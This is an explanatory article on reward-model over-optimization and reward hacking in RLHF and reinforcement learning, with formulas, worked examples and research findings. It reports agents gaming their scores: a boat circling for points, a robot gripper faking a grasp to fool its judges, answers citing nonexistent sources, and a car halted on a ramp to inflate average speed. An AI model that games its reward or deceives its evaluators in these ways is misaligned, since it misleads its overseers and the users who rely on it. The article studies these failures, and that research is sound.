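# Reward-model over-optimization: how the choice of training objective determines what a model learns to do

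## How a training score selects among behaviours

Reward-model over-optimization occurs when training keeps raising a machine-learning system's score while the quality that developers wanted the score to track stalls or falls. The name comes from chatbot training, where the score usually comes from a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two answers a judge would prefer. Other scores fail in the same way. Developers have also trained systems on game points, user approval, marks for right answers and software tests, all of which stand in for something harder to measure.

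Developers train models on stand-ins for people's real preferences because they have little choice. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that real preferences are expensive to collect, noisy and hard to observe. Qualities such as truthfulness are also hard to reduce to a simple formula. The choice of score therefore determines, mostly through simple arithmetic, much of what the finished model does, including behaviours that nobody chose.

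### The policy and its starting point

A language model writes a response one piece at a time, drawing each piece from a probability distribution over possible continuations. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its pieces. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. In reinforcement learning, the rule by which an agent picks its actions is called a *policy*. A language model is a policy in this sense, with the prompt as the situation and the complete response as the action.

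A policy is a mixture of behaviours, and training changes how often each one occurs. A model asked the same question a hundred times may sometimes answer well, sometimes ramble and occasionally make something up.

The mixture of behaviours comes first from pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents. A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example using the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained model from Meta, named George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a note on the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had also gone through the later stages of training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

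The first of those later stages is *supervised fine-tuning*. Developers collect prompts with good responses, many of them written by people, and train the model to give those responses a higher probability. This works well for teaching the form of an answer, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), describes its limits. Good demonstrations are expensive. Tone, politeness and creativity have no single correct response to imitate, and people find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write the ideal one.

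### Turning comparisons into a score

That last fact is the basis of *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, usually shortened to RLHF. Annotators see two responses to one prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit a *reward model* to the picks: a model that assigns each response a number, r, such that differences between the numbers predict the choices. The usual link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

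P(judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The formula gives two responses with equal rewards the same chance of being chosen. If one reward is higher by 1, that response has a 73% chance, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 88%. Adding 10 to every reward does not change any prediction, because the formula uses only the gap between rewards. To build the reward model, developers commonly take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with one that produces a single number. They then train the whole network to maximize the probability that the formula assigns to the recorded choices.

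A training score combines everything that influenced the judge into a single number. Liu and colleagues use a running example from PRISM, a collection of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change and suggested checking a recent source. The second answer was longer, more cautious and more up to date, but the label records only that it won. Finding out which of these qualities mattered takes many other comparisons, such as long wrong answers against short right ones, and the annotators may never have seen enough of them.

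Length, caution and factual accuracy are examples of *features*, measurable properties of a response. A fitted reward model gives each feature a *weight*, the amount by which the reward falls when the feature is removed from a response and nothing else changes. The model learns these weights from the comparisons, and nobody sets them by hand.

Developers can also get the score from another AI model that judges in place of people or, for mathematics and programming, from a checker that awards 1 for a correct result and 0 for anything else. Wang and colleagues treat all these scores as imperfect summaries of what the developers want, commonly called *proxy rewards*.

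### Two ways to optimize

The simplest way to use a proxy reward is *best-of-n* sampling, which does not change the model. The system draws n responses to a prompt, scores them all, and shows the user the highest-scoring one. Drawing more samples raises the chance that at least one scores very well.

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The policy produces responses without being shown the right answers, and an algorithm uses the scores of those responses to adjust the policy so that high-scoring ones become more likely. Lambert illustrates this with a thermostat that earns a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of its target. At first it switches the heater on and off at random, but after enough trial and error it heats the room when the room is cold. Unlike the thermostat, a language model starts with many abilities, which its developers want to keep.

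For that reason they rarely maximize the reward alone. The standard *training objective*, meaning the single number that training pushes up, with all its parts, is

mean reward − λ × KL(new policy ‖ starting policy)

The second term is a penalty on *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the starting model. To estimate it, one samples responses from the new policy, takes the natural logarithm of the ratio of each response's new probability to its old one, and averages the results, which are in nats. Identical policies have a divergence of zero, and a response that training has made 57 times likelier contributes about 4 nats each time it is sampled. The penalty is therefore largest when the policy puts a lot of probability where the starting model put very little. The KL weight, λ, sets the strength of the penalty, so a larger λ keeps the policy closer to the starting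 model even when moving further would increase reward. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, most RLHF implementations still rely on a penalty of this kind.

The penalty addresses a problem long known outside machine learning as Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A reward model learns from a particular collection of responses, and among similar responses a higher score usually means a better answer. But optimization moves the policy towards responses that were rare or absent in that collection, and these may score highly for reasons other than quality.

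*Over-optimization* is the stage of training at which proxy reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. *Reward hacking* means scoring highly by a strategy that the designers did not intend and would reject. It can occur without over-optimization, since a policy may learn a hack while its answers still improve on average. Researchers use the terms loosely. Wang and colleagues list them among "synonymous or closely related" terms, but also cite a stricter definition by Skalse and colleagues, under which reward hacking occurs only if optimizing the proxy lowers the true reward. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a weaker condition, that true quality stays flat, and cites experiments by Gao and colleagues in which quality rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point.

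### What the optimum looks like

For the objective with the KL penalty, mathematics gives the best possible policy exactly:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / λ)

The sign ∝ means that each response's new probability is its old probability times the exponential factor, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The proof is short, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives it in a few lines. Suppose one shifts a sliver of probability onto some response. The objective gains that response's reward and loses, through the penalty, λ × (log(new probability / old probability) + 1). At the optimum this net gain has to be the same for every response. If it were higher for one than for another, moving a little more probability from the second to the first would raise the objective, and the policy would not have been optimal.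 Setting the net gain equal to a constant and rearranging gives

log(new probability) = log(old probability) + reward / λ + constant

and taking exponentials of both sides gives the formula.

The result is much older than chatbots. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) identifies it with the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution of statistical physics, traces it through control theory in the work of Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007), and notes that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

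Optimization reweights the behaviours that the model already produces according to their reward. A response with zero probability under the starting policy still has zero probability afterwards, however large its reward. Two responses with the same reward keep their original probability ratio. When their rewards differ, training multiplies the odds of the higher-reward response over the other by exp(gap / λ), where the gap is the difference in reward. If the two responses differ in only one feature, the gap is that feature's effect on the reward.

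Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the odds that a judge prefers the higher-scoring of two responses are exp(gap), where gap is the difference in their rewards. Training multiplies the policy's odds of giving that response rather than the other by exp(gap / λ), which is the judge's odds raised to the power 1/λ. Suppose a judge prefers answers with bullet points 55% of the time, other things being equal, which is odds of 1.22 to 1. With λ at 0.05, training multiplies the policy's odds of using bullet points by 1.22 to the twentieth power, or about 55. A policy that used them in half its answers would end up using them in 98%. The policy ends up favouring bullet points far more strongly than the judge does, even though the reward model in this example has learned the judge's preference perfectly.

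The formula describes the end point of an ideal optimizer. Real training proceeds in small steps from a limited number of sampled responses, and the usual algorithms only approximate the optimum. A behaviour so rare that it is never sampled earns no reward. A change to the network that makes one response more likely will also change the probability of similar responses. The formula is therefore more useful for predicting the direction in which a score pushes behaviour, and how that push grows as λ shrinks, than for predicting exactly what a particular model will do.

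### Three answers and one bad price

An invented example illustrates the formula. A model gives three kinds of answer to a prompt: a useless one 59% of the time, a good one 40% of the time and a trick 1% of the time. The trick might be a confident answer that cites a nonexistent source, which the reward model scores highly but which misleads the user. The proxy rewards are 0 for the useless answer, 1 for the good one and 2 for the trick. The true values are 0, 1 and −1.

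At λ = 0.25, the exponential factors are exp(0) = 1, exp(4) ≈ 54.6 and exp(8) ≈ 2,981. Multiplying these by the starting probabilities gives weights of 0.59, 21.8 and 29.8, which add up to about 52.2. The trick's new share is 29.8 / 52.2, or 57%. The same calculation for other values of λ gives the following.

| Policy | Useless | Good | Trick | Mean proxy reward | Mean true value | KL divergence (nats) |
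|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 59% | 40% | 1% | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0 |
| λ = 1 | 34% | 62% | 4% | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| λ = 0.5 | 14% | 72% | 13% | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| λ = 0.25 | 1% | 42% | 57% | 1.56 | −0.15 | 2.28 |

The proxy reward rises all the way down the table. The true value rises, levels off at a peak of about 0.62 near λ = 0.64, and then collapses. Gentle optimization helps because most of the probability starts on the useless answer and the good answer, and the score ranks those two correctly. As the useless answer becomes rare, further optimization mainly shifts probability from the good answer to the trick, because the score wrongly ranks the trick higher. The trick becomes more common from the first step. At λ = 0.5 it is already 13 times as common as at the start, though the mean true value is still well above where it began.

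Ordinary checks would give little warning. When two answers drawn from the starting policy differ in kind, the proxy reward ranks them correctly 96% of the time. A developer who reads fifty answers before training has about a 60% chance of seeing no trick. Liu and colleagues make the general point that a reward model's accuracy on existing comparisons does not show whether it is safe to optimize, because that depends on its accuracy on the responses that optimization will favour.

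Best-of-n has the same problem. Keeping the best-scoring of 4 answers raises the mean true value from 0.39 to 0.80. The mean falls to 0.70 with 16 answers and to 0.05 with 64, because a batch of 64 contains a trick nearly half the time, and the trick is selected whenever it appears. Unlike reinforcement learning, best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so raising the trick's reward from 2 to 20 would change nothing, whereas the exponential formula depends heavily on the size of the gap.

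*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026), an economist's treatment of the same formula, gives a similar example. A rare hack starts at a frequency of 2% and earns a reward of 0.64, barely more than the 0.62 of the best answer. As λ shrinks towards zero, the hack still displaces every other answer, and the mean chance that an answer is acceptable drops from 0.743 to 0.4. But because the gap in reward is so small, λ must fall below roughly 0.006 before the hack becomes more common than the best answer. A behaviour whose reward is slightly too high may therefore do no visible harm at larger values of λ, yet dominate when λ is very small.

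If the trick in the three-answer example earns 0 instead of 2, with the same starting policy and λ = 0.25, the good answer reaches 97%, the trick nearly vanishes, and the mean true value is 0.97. This is better than any result in the table, where the same λ produced the worst row. Gans proves that if the reward equals true quality, optimizing against it never lowers average quality, at any λ. The harm in the first version came from the trick's incorrect reward, and λ determined how much of that harm appeared.

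The developer does not have this table. The true values are hard to measure, the list of possible behaviours is far too long, and the reward for each behaviour is implicit in a reward model or in how someone wrote a test. It may still be possible to predict some of the effects of training, because under mild optimization a behaviour becomes more common to the extent that it correlates with reward in the model's own responses. Whether the score comes from a game, a panel of judges, a crowd of users or a set of software tests, the developer needs to find out which behaviours it will make more common.

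## Hand-written rewards in games and simulators

Before reward models became common, researchers usually wrote the score themselves, as a formula based on quantities that a game or simulator could measure. Many still do, for example when they score coding agents with software tests. The best-known failure of a hand-written score comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent the company trained on the game's own points.

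Most people who play CoastRunners try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. Researchers who trained an agent on the game's score assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. The agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its laps to hit them just after they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but still scored on average 20% more than human players.

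DeepMind (2020) treats the CoastRunners targets as a *shaping reward*, which rewards steps toward a goal to make the goal easier to learn. Shaping rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based", meaning that the designer assigns a value to every position and rewards the agent for the change in value as it moves. Without discounting, a boat that circled back to its starting point would receive no net reward under such a scheme, whereas the CoastRunners targets gave it more reward on every lap.

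### A gripper that fooled its judges

OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. The following year, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) presented an early form of RLHF that could supply this feedback. People compared pairs of one- to two-second video clips and kept judging new clips while the policy trained. The reward model scored each clip by adding up the rewards it predicted for each moment.

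OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same work, compares this method with a hand-written score. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 judgements, which took less than an hour. The researchers then spent two hours writing a formula that rewarded backward rotation, with adjustments for height and other measurements, and got a less elegant flip.

The same post reports that a robot trained to grasp objects instead placed its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. This robot's reward came from human judges rather than a hand-written score, but the failure resembles the boat's. The judges saw the scene from only one camera, so they rewarded the robot when it appeared to grasp the object. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the judges estimate depth.

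Christiano and colleagues found another failure when they collected all the judgements at the start of training. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The reward model had captured only part of the game's true reward, and the judges never saw the later play that would have shown what was missing.

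### Nine flawed scores

The boat and gripper examples show that a score can fail, but not how often this happens or whether the problem gets worse as agents become more capable. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied both questions in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, using simulators in which they could define both a true reward and a flawed proxy. They trained each agent on the proxy alone, then measured its performance on the true reward.

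The experiments used four environments. In the first, a policy controls the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers. In the second, the policy tightens or loosens social-distancing rules during a COVID-19 outbreak in a simulated population modelled on Austin, Texas. The third is Riverraid, an Atari game about flying a plane over a river. In the fourth, the policy gives insulin to a simulated patient with Type 1 diabetes, based on noisy blood glucose readings.

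Pan and colleagues sorted their nine proxies into three kinds. A *misweighting* proxy includes the right considerations but gives them the wrong relative importance. An *ontological* proxy uses a different quantity to capture the same idea, such as average speed instead of commute time. A *scope* proxy measures the right thing over too small an area or period, as when a city monitors traffic only on its highways and pushes congestion onto local streets.

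| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Kind | Did true reward fall? | Was the fall abrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | Misweighting | No | – |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
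| COVID-19 | Gives too little weight to health | Misweighting | No | – |
| COVID-19 | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | Misweighting | No | – |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | – |
| Glucose | Uses health risk instead of treatment cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

To vary capability, Pan and colleagues mainly changed the size of the neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the environment. Larger networks tended to earn more proxy reward, but in five of the nine cases they earned less true reward. In four of those five, past some critical size, the proxy reward jumped, the true reward dropped sharply, and the agent behaved in a visibly different way. The researchers call this a *phase transition* and conclude that extending a smooth trend from smaller agents would not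 have predicted it.

Network size is an imperfect measure of capability, so they tried three others. Giving the cars finer control over their acceleration left the proxy reward roughly constant and lowered the true reward. Testing more of the population for COVID-19, which gave the policy better information, slightly lowered the true reward with little change in the proxy. In Riverraid, longer training on the proxy that underweights smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it. The table lists that proxy as harmless, apparently because its classifications are based mainly on comparing network sizes. A proxy that passes one test of this kind can therefore still fail another. The effect of size also doesn't carry over directly to language models, where policy size mattered much less in later experiments.

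### The traffic example step by step

In the clearest of the abrupt cases, cars on a ramp must merge onto a busy highway. The intended goal is a short average commute, and the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. The proxy seems reasonable because faster traffic usually means shorter journeys.

Smaller networks learned to merge the car onto the highway, which slowed traffic there slightly. Larger networks instead learned to stop the car on the ramp and leave it there. Highway traffic no longer had to brake for it, and because the cars on the highway greatly outnumbered those on the ramp, the average speed went up.

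An invented example shows why the two scores disagree. Suppose 19 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the ramp car merges, all 20 cars average 20 metres per second. If it stays put, the other 19 travel at 25 metres per second and the average over all 20 is 23.75, so the proxy score is higher when the car stops.

If the ramp car merges, every car takes 50 seconds to travel one kilometre. If it stops, the other 19 take 40 seconds each, while its own journey lasts as long as it waits. After four minutes the average journey time is back to 50 seconds, and it keeps rising after that. The average commute can therefore grow without limit, even though one stopped car can lower the average speed only by its own share.

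Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) reran this case in *Correlated Proxies* and measured the loss. Their true reward was negative total commute time, so values closer to zero are better. A policy that imitated human driving scored −2.28 thousand. The policy trained on average speed scored −57.38 thousand, about 25 times worse, while one trained directly on the true reward scored −0.93 thousand.

The proxy would have looked sound in a check on ordinary driving. Laidlaw and colleagues found that higher average speed went with shorter commutes under the human-like policy. The correlation broke down because human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a ramp, so normal traffic contained almost no examples of the behaviour that training would select. Pan and colleagues likewise found that the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated in most of their cases, even in fully trained agents.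 The merging example was the only one with a negative correlation.

They also tried to detect bad policies without the true reward, by comparing each policy's actions with those of a smaller policy that people had checked. They scored each detector by how often it rated a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a good one. Guessing would score 50%. For the average-speed proxy, the three reported detectors scored 53%, 55% and 71%. Each scored below 60% on at least one of the five tasks.

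### Disputed failures

Some of the other results depend on what counts as the true goal. In the COVID-19 case, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because the policy restricted people before clear signs of infection, and their true reward includes a political penalty for doing so.

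The glucose case is even more debatable. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, and at $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit, their treatment cost more overall. This is a failure for a patient who has to minimize costs, and cost is the true reward in this experiment. Laidlaw and colleagues reversed the roles, using health as the true reward and a proxy that prioritized the cost of insulin. The policy trained on that proxy did much worse on health than their starting policy, scoring −599 thousand against −72.6 thousand.

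In Riverraid, one flawed proxy did no harm. It rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, while the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks shot less but flew better, and they earned points by surviving long enough to pass checkpoints. But some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the game clock kept running, so they earned a high proxy reward for doing nothing.

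### When two rewards can conflict

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy could never cause this sort of trouble. They call a pair of reward functions *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies that the rewards rank in opposite orders. In symbols, with J₁ and J₂ for the average total reward that a policy earns under each function, there must be policies π and π′ such that

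J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Two rewards are unhackable if changing from one policy to another can never raise one reward and lower the other. Hackability is broader than the paraphrase by Wang and colleagues, in which optimizing the proxy has to lower the true reward. The formal definition requires only that two policies with this conflict exist, whether or not training would ever find them. The definition is also symmetric, so it doesn't matter which reward is the proxy. If health and cost conflict in the glucose simulator, they conflict in both versions of the experiment.

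Skalse and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each room at 1. If the proxy gives a reward of 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, the proxy and the owner's true reward form a hackable pair, since the proxy ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. The pair is unhackable if the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, because no choice of rooms then scores higher on the proxy than another choice while being worth less to the owner.

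That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose it cleans each room half the time, which earns 1.0 from the second proxy and is worth 1.5 to the owner. If it instead cleans the attic 60% of the time and the kitchen 30%, with no other change, the proxy reward rises to 1.1 and the true value falls to 1.4. Shrinking both changes by the same factor preserves the conflict, so there are policies arbitrarily close to the starting one that the proxy ranks above it and the true reward ranks below it.

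The main theorem generalizes this example. It assumes that there are finitely many situations and actions, that there are at least two actions, and that the agent can reach every situation. It applies to any set of policies that contains an *open set*, which roughly means that it includes some policy along with every slight variation in that policy's action probabilities. If two rewards are unhackable on such a set, and neither gives every policy in it the same value, they rank the policies identically.

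The reason is that a policy's average reward is the sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, multiplied by the reward for doing so. Each reward function has a direction of steepest increase in the space of these frequencies. Unless the proxy and the true reward share the same direction, some small change in the policy raises one and lowers the other, as the change in cleaning habits did. A proxy that is safe over all policies must therefore either rank them exactly as the true reward does or give every policy the same reward, which makes it useless. A potential-based shaping reward meets this standard because it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but designers usually write a simplified version of the goal, which does not meet it.

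Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still holds for just the policies within any fixed margin of the best one, and for just those that are nearly deterministic. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the same theorem in a different way. It also proves a similar theorem for simulator errors, such as the Riverraid bug, where the reward may be correct but the model of the world is wrong.

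### The policies that training reaches

The theorem concerns which policies exist, but a training run produces only a short sequence of them. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and they say their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a conflict between two policies even if their true rewards barely differ. It also counts policies that earn high true reward but little proxy reward. Their example is a dishwashing robot that solves climate change, which training a robot to wash dishes is unlikely to produce.

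Their results for a finite list of policies are more encouraging. They prove that any true reward has a useful proxy that is unhackable on the list without ranking every policy identically. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a minor condition that the original proof needed, ruling out lists whose action frequencies all lie on a single line. The policies that a training run passes through form a finite list, but the developer does not know that list in advance, and it changes with the proxy. The result also guarantees only that some suitable proxy exists, not that the developer has chosen one.

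True reward fell in only five of Pan and colleagues' nine comparisons. The theorem does not distinguish those five from the other four. None of the nine proxies was equivalent to the true reward, so the theorem would lead one to expect all nine to be hackable.

Later definitions therefore compare fewer policies. Laidlaw and colleagues start from a base policy, such as human-like driving, and require the proxy to correlate with the true reward under that policy. They call the proxy hackable if optimizing it fully gives a worse true reward than the base policy. Average speed is hackable by this definition, but when they penalized the cars for straying too far from the situations and actions typical of human-like driving, training on it improved the true reward from −2,280 to −1,150. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) narrows the comparison to a reference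 policy and the best policy under a corrected proxy, and proves that the corrected proxy is unhackable for those two policies.

Another way to stay among safe policies is to stop training early. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats the proxy reward and the true reward as directions, and the developer sets an upper limit on the angle between them. Training then stops before any possible true reward within that angle would begin to fall. This protects against the worst case, but most of the rewards within the angle would still have been rising when training stopped.

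## Measuring over-optimization with a stand-in for human judgement

In a simulator, researchers can write down the true reward and measure when it falls. Nobody has such a formula for the quality of a written answer, so the direct way to check whether training still helps is to ask people. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) did this with models that summarize Reddit posts.

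The OpenAI team trained these models by RLHF, with a KL penalty. At moderate strength this worked well. People preferred summaries from a policy with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to human-written ones 61% of the time. They preferred summaries from a model ten times as large, trained only by supervised fine-tuning, to the human-written ones 43% of the time.

To test how far they could optimize against a reward model, the team trained policies against an earlier version of it, using different values of λ. Hired raters then compared each policy's summaries with the human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. As λ shrank further, the policies earned more reward but the raters liked their summaries less, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with the raters' choices.

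One over-optimized policy had moved about 250 nats from its starting point, compared with 14 and 18 nats for the team's two final policies. It summarized a post about a broken fridge as "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and ended with "pls halp". Its summaries of posts about a roommate's rent and a password left on a work computer repeated much of this wording, including the mentions of stubbornness and a compromise offer, the three question marks and the plea for help. They still gave the gist of each post.

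In another test, the same team found a reward-model bias that may explain the pleas. They took posts from a Reddit forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end of human-written summaries. Their final 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the altered version higher 66% of the time, compared with about 25% for a 6.7-billion-parameter model. The over-optimized policy had trained against an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter model, so it plausibly learned the pleas from a similar bias, but the test doesn't prove this.

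Hand-designed metrics for summaries fail in a similar way. ROUGE measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. When Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n to pick summaries with high ROUGE scores, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they used any of their reward models.

### Replacing people with a model

Measuring this decline precisely with human raters would be very expensive. If people prefer one policy's summaries about half the time, estimating that rate with a standard error of one percentage point takes 2,500 comparisons. Measuring twenty points on a curve this precisely would take 50,000. Stiennon and colleagues collected only about 65,000 in their whole project, over thousands of hours of work. The judgements also get harder as the policy improves. Two raters agreed on 71% of pairs written by the larger supervised model, but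 only about 60% of pairs written by the policy trained from it.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense of human judgements by using a reward model instead. The model had 6 billion parameters, and OpenAI had built it for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They defined a response's true quality as the score this model gave it, called the *gold reward*. The policy never trained directly on the gold reward, but the researchers could compute it for any response at little cost.

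They began with language models of the GPT-3 family, fine-tuned on human demonstrations of how to follow instructions. For each prompt, the policy wrote a pair of responses and the gold model picked the one it scored higher. This produced 100,000 artificial comparisons, of which the researchers held back 10% for testing. They used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. (Two even smaller ones did little better than guessing, so the researchers excluded them.)

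They then optimized policies against each proxy and tracked both scores. Most experiments used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters, and a few used one with 6 billion. They used either best-of-n or *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how much the policy changes in each update. The KL weight λ was zero in all the reinforcement-learning runs except those that tested the penalty.

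The gold model was more consistent than any group of people because it always picked the response with the higher gold score, even when the two scores were nearly equal. The researchers had tried making its choices partly random, as a human rater's might be, but this made the results noisier.

### How far each method moves the policy

To compare policies, Gao and colleagues measured how far each one had moved from its starting point. For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on n:

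KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

To see why, let u be the share of the starting policy's responses that score below a given response. For a randomly drawn response, u is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. Best-of-n selects a response if the other n − 1 all score below it, which happens with probability uⁿ⁻¹. Any of the n draws could be the one selected, so best-of-n makes the response n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as it was under the starting policy. The KL divergence is the average of log(n × uⁿ⁻¹) over the responses best-of-n selects. This equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u, and the average of log u is −1/n for the highest of n random draws. The calculation assumes that no two responses have the same score.

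Four samples therefore move the policy by 0.6 nats, 64 samples by 3.2 nats and 1,000 samples by 5.9 nats. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarization typically reached about 10 nats before true quality began to fall. Best-of-n would need around 60,000 samples per prompt to move the policy that far, which is impractical.

The same KL divergence from the starting policy doesn't represent the same amount of optimization in reinforcement learning as in best-of-n. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning had to move the policy much further than best-of-n to get the same improvement, and moved it further before quality fell. Best-of-n only chooses among responses sampled from the starting policy. In reinforcement learning, each update builds on the last, and without a KL penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of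 the number of steps. Some of that movement may change the policy's wording without affecting either reward model's score.

Reinforcement learning and best-of-n look more alike when compared at equal proxy reward. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy reward to match best-of-n's gold reward, but its gold reward eventually peaked higher. Stiennon and colleagues had similarly found that human raters judged the two methods about equally good at a given average reward.

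### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence. For small changes to a policy, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so its square root behaves more like an ordinary distance. They set the starting policy's average gold reward to zero and found that two formulas fitted the results well. For best-of-n, the formula is

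gold reward = d × (α − β × d)

and for reinforcement learning it is

gold reward = d × (α − β × log d)

The coefficient α describes the initial benefit of optimization, and β describes how strongly that benefit fades with distance. The researchers estimated both from the data, separately for each method.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. The slope of the best-of-n curve is α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β), with a height of α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum gold score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) The slope of the reinforcement-learning curve is α − β log d − β, so it peaks where log d = α/β − 1, with a height of β times that value of d.

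For example, if α is 0.9 and β is 0.2 in the best-of-n formula (both values are invented), the peak is at d = 0.9/0.4 = 2.25. This corresponds to a KL divergence of about 5.1 nats, or n near 430.

| Samples (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 1.78 | 0.97 |
| 430 | 5.1 | 2.25 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 1.01 |
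| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.85 |

Four samples provide more than half of the possible gain, while going from 64 to 430 adds only 0.04. The decline is just as gradual, and quality would return to its starting level at d = 4.5, which would take about 1.7 billion samples per prompt. A developer who uses best-of-n would therefore run out of computing power long before seriously harming quality. Reinforcement learning can reach much larger KL divergences, because the compute it needs does not grow exponentially with the divergence.

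The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula accurately predicted the gold scores. This was a demanding test because they had fixed the formula before seeing the new data.

The reinforcement-learning formula has weaker support. The researchers checked it by fitting the early part of each run and predicting the rest, but they had already seen all the data when they chose it. It also can't be right very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes this problem, but it made predictions considerably worse at larger distances.

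Developers can't use either formula as a warning during ordinary training, because both require gold scores. They usually see only the proxy score, and Gao and colleagues did not find a satisfactory formula for that. The proxy score rose roughly in proportion to d, but a straight line did not fit well enough for prediction.

### Larger proxies and more comparisons

Larger proxy reward models led to higher gold scores and less over-optimization. With the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons, the coefficients changed smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of proxy size. For reinforcement learning, the same α worked for every proxy, and only β fell as proxy size increased. These patterns allowed the researchers to estimate the peak score for one size of proxy from the results for others.

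A small fall in β can make the gold reward peak higher and much further from the start. If α is 0.9 and β is 0.4 in the reinforcement-learning formula, the gold reward peaks at 1.4, about 12 nats from the start. If β falls to 0.3, it peaks at 2.2, at about 55 nats. These values are also invented, but they illustrate why a slightly more reliable reward model might allow much more training.

Larger proxies were also closer in size to the gold model, and may have scored well partly because they resembled it. However, more recent work on real training runs also suggests that larger reward models work better. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, compared reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters used to train the same policy. The largest gave the best results on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, after adjusting for style. The smallest tended to raise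 its scores by making the policy's answers longer.

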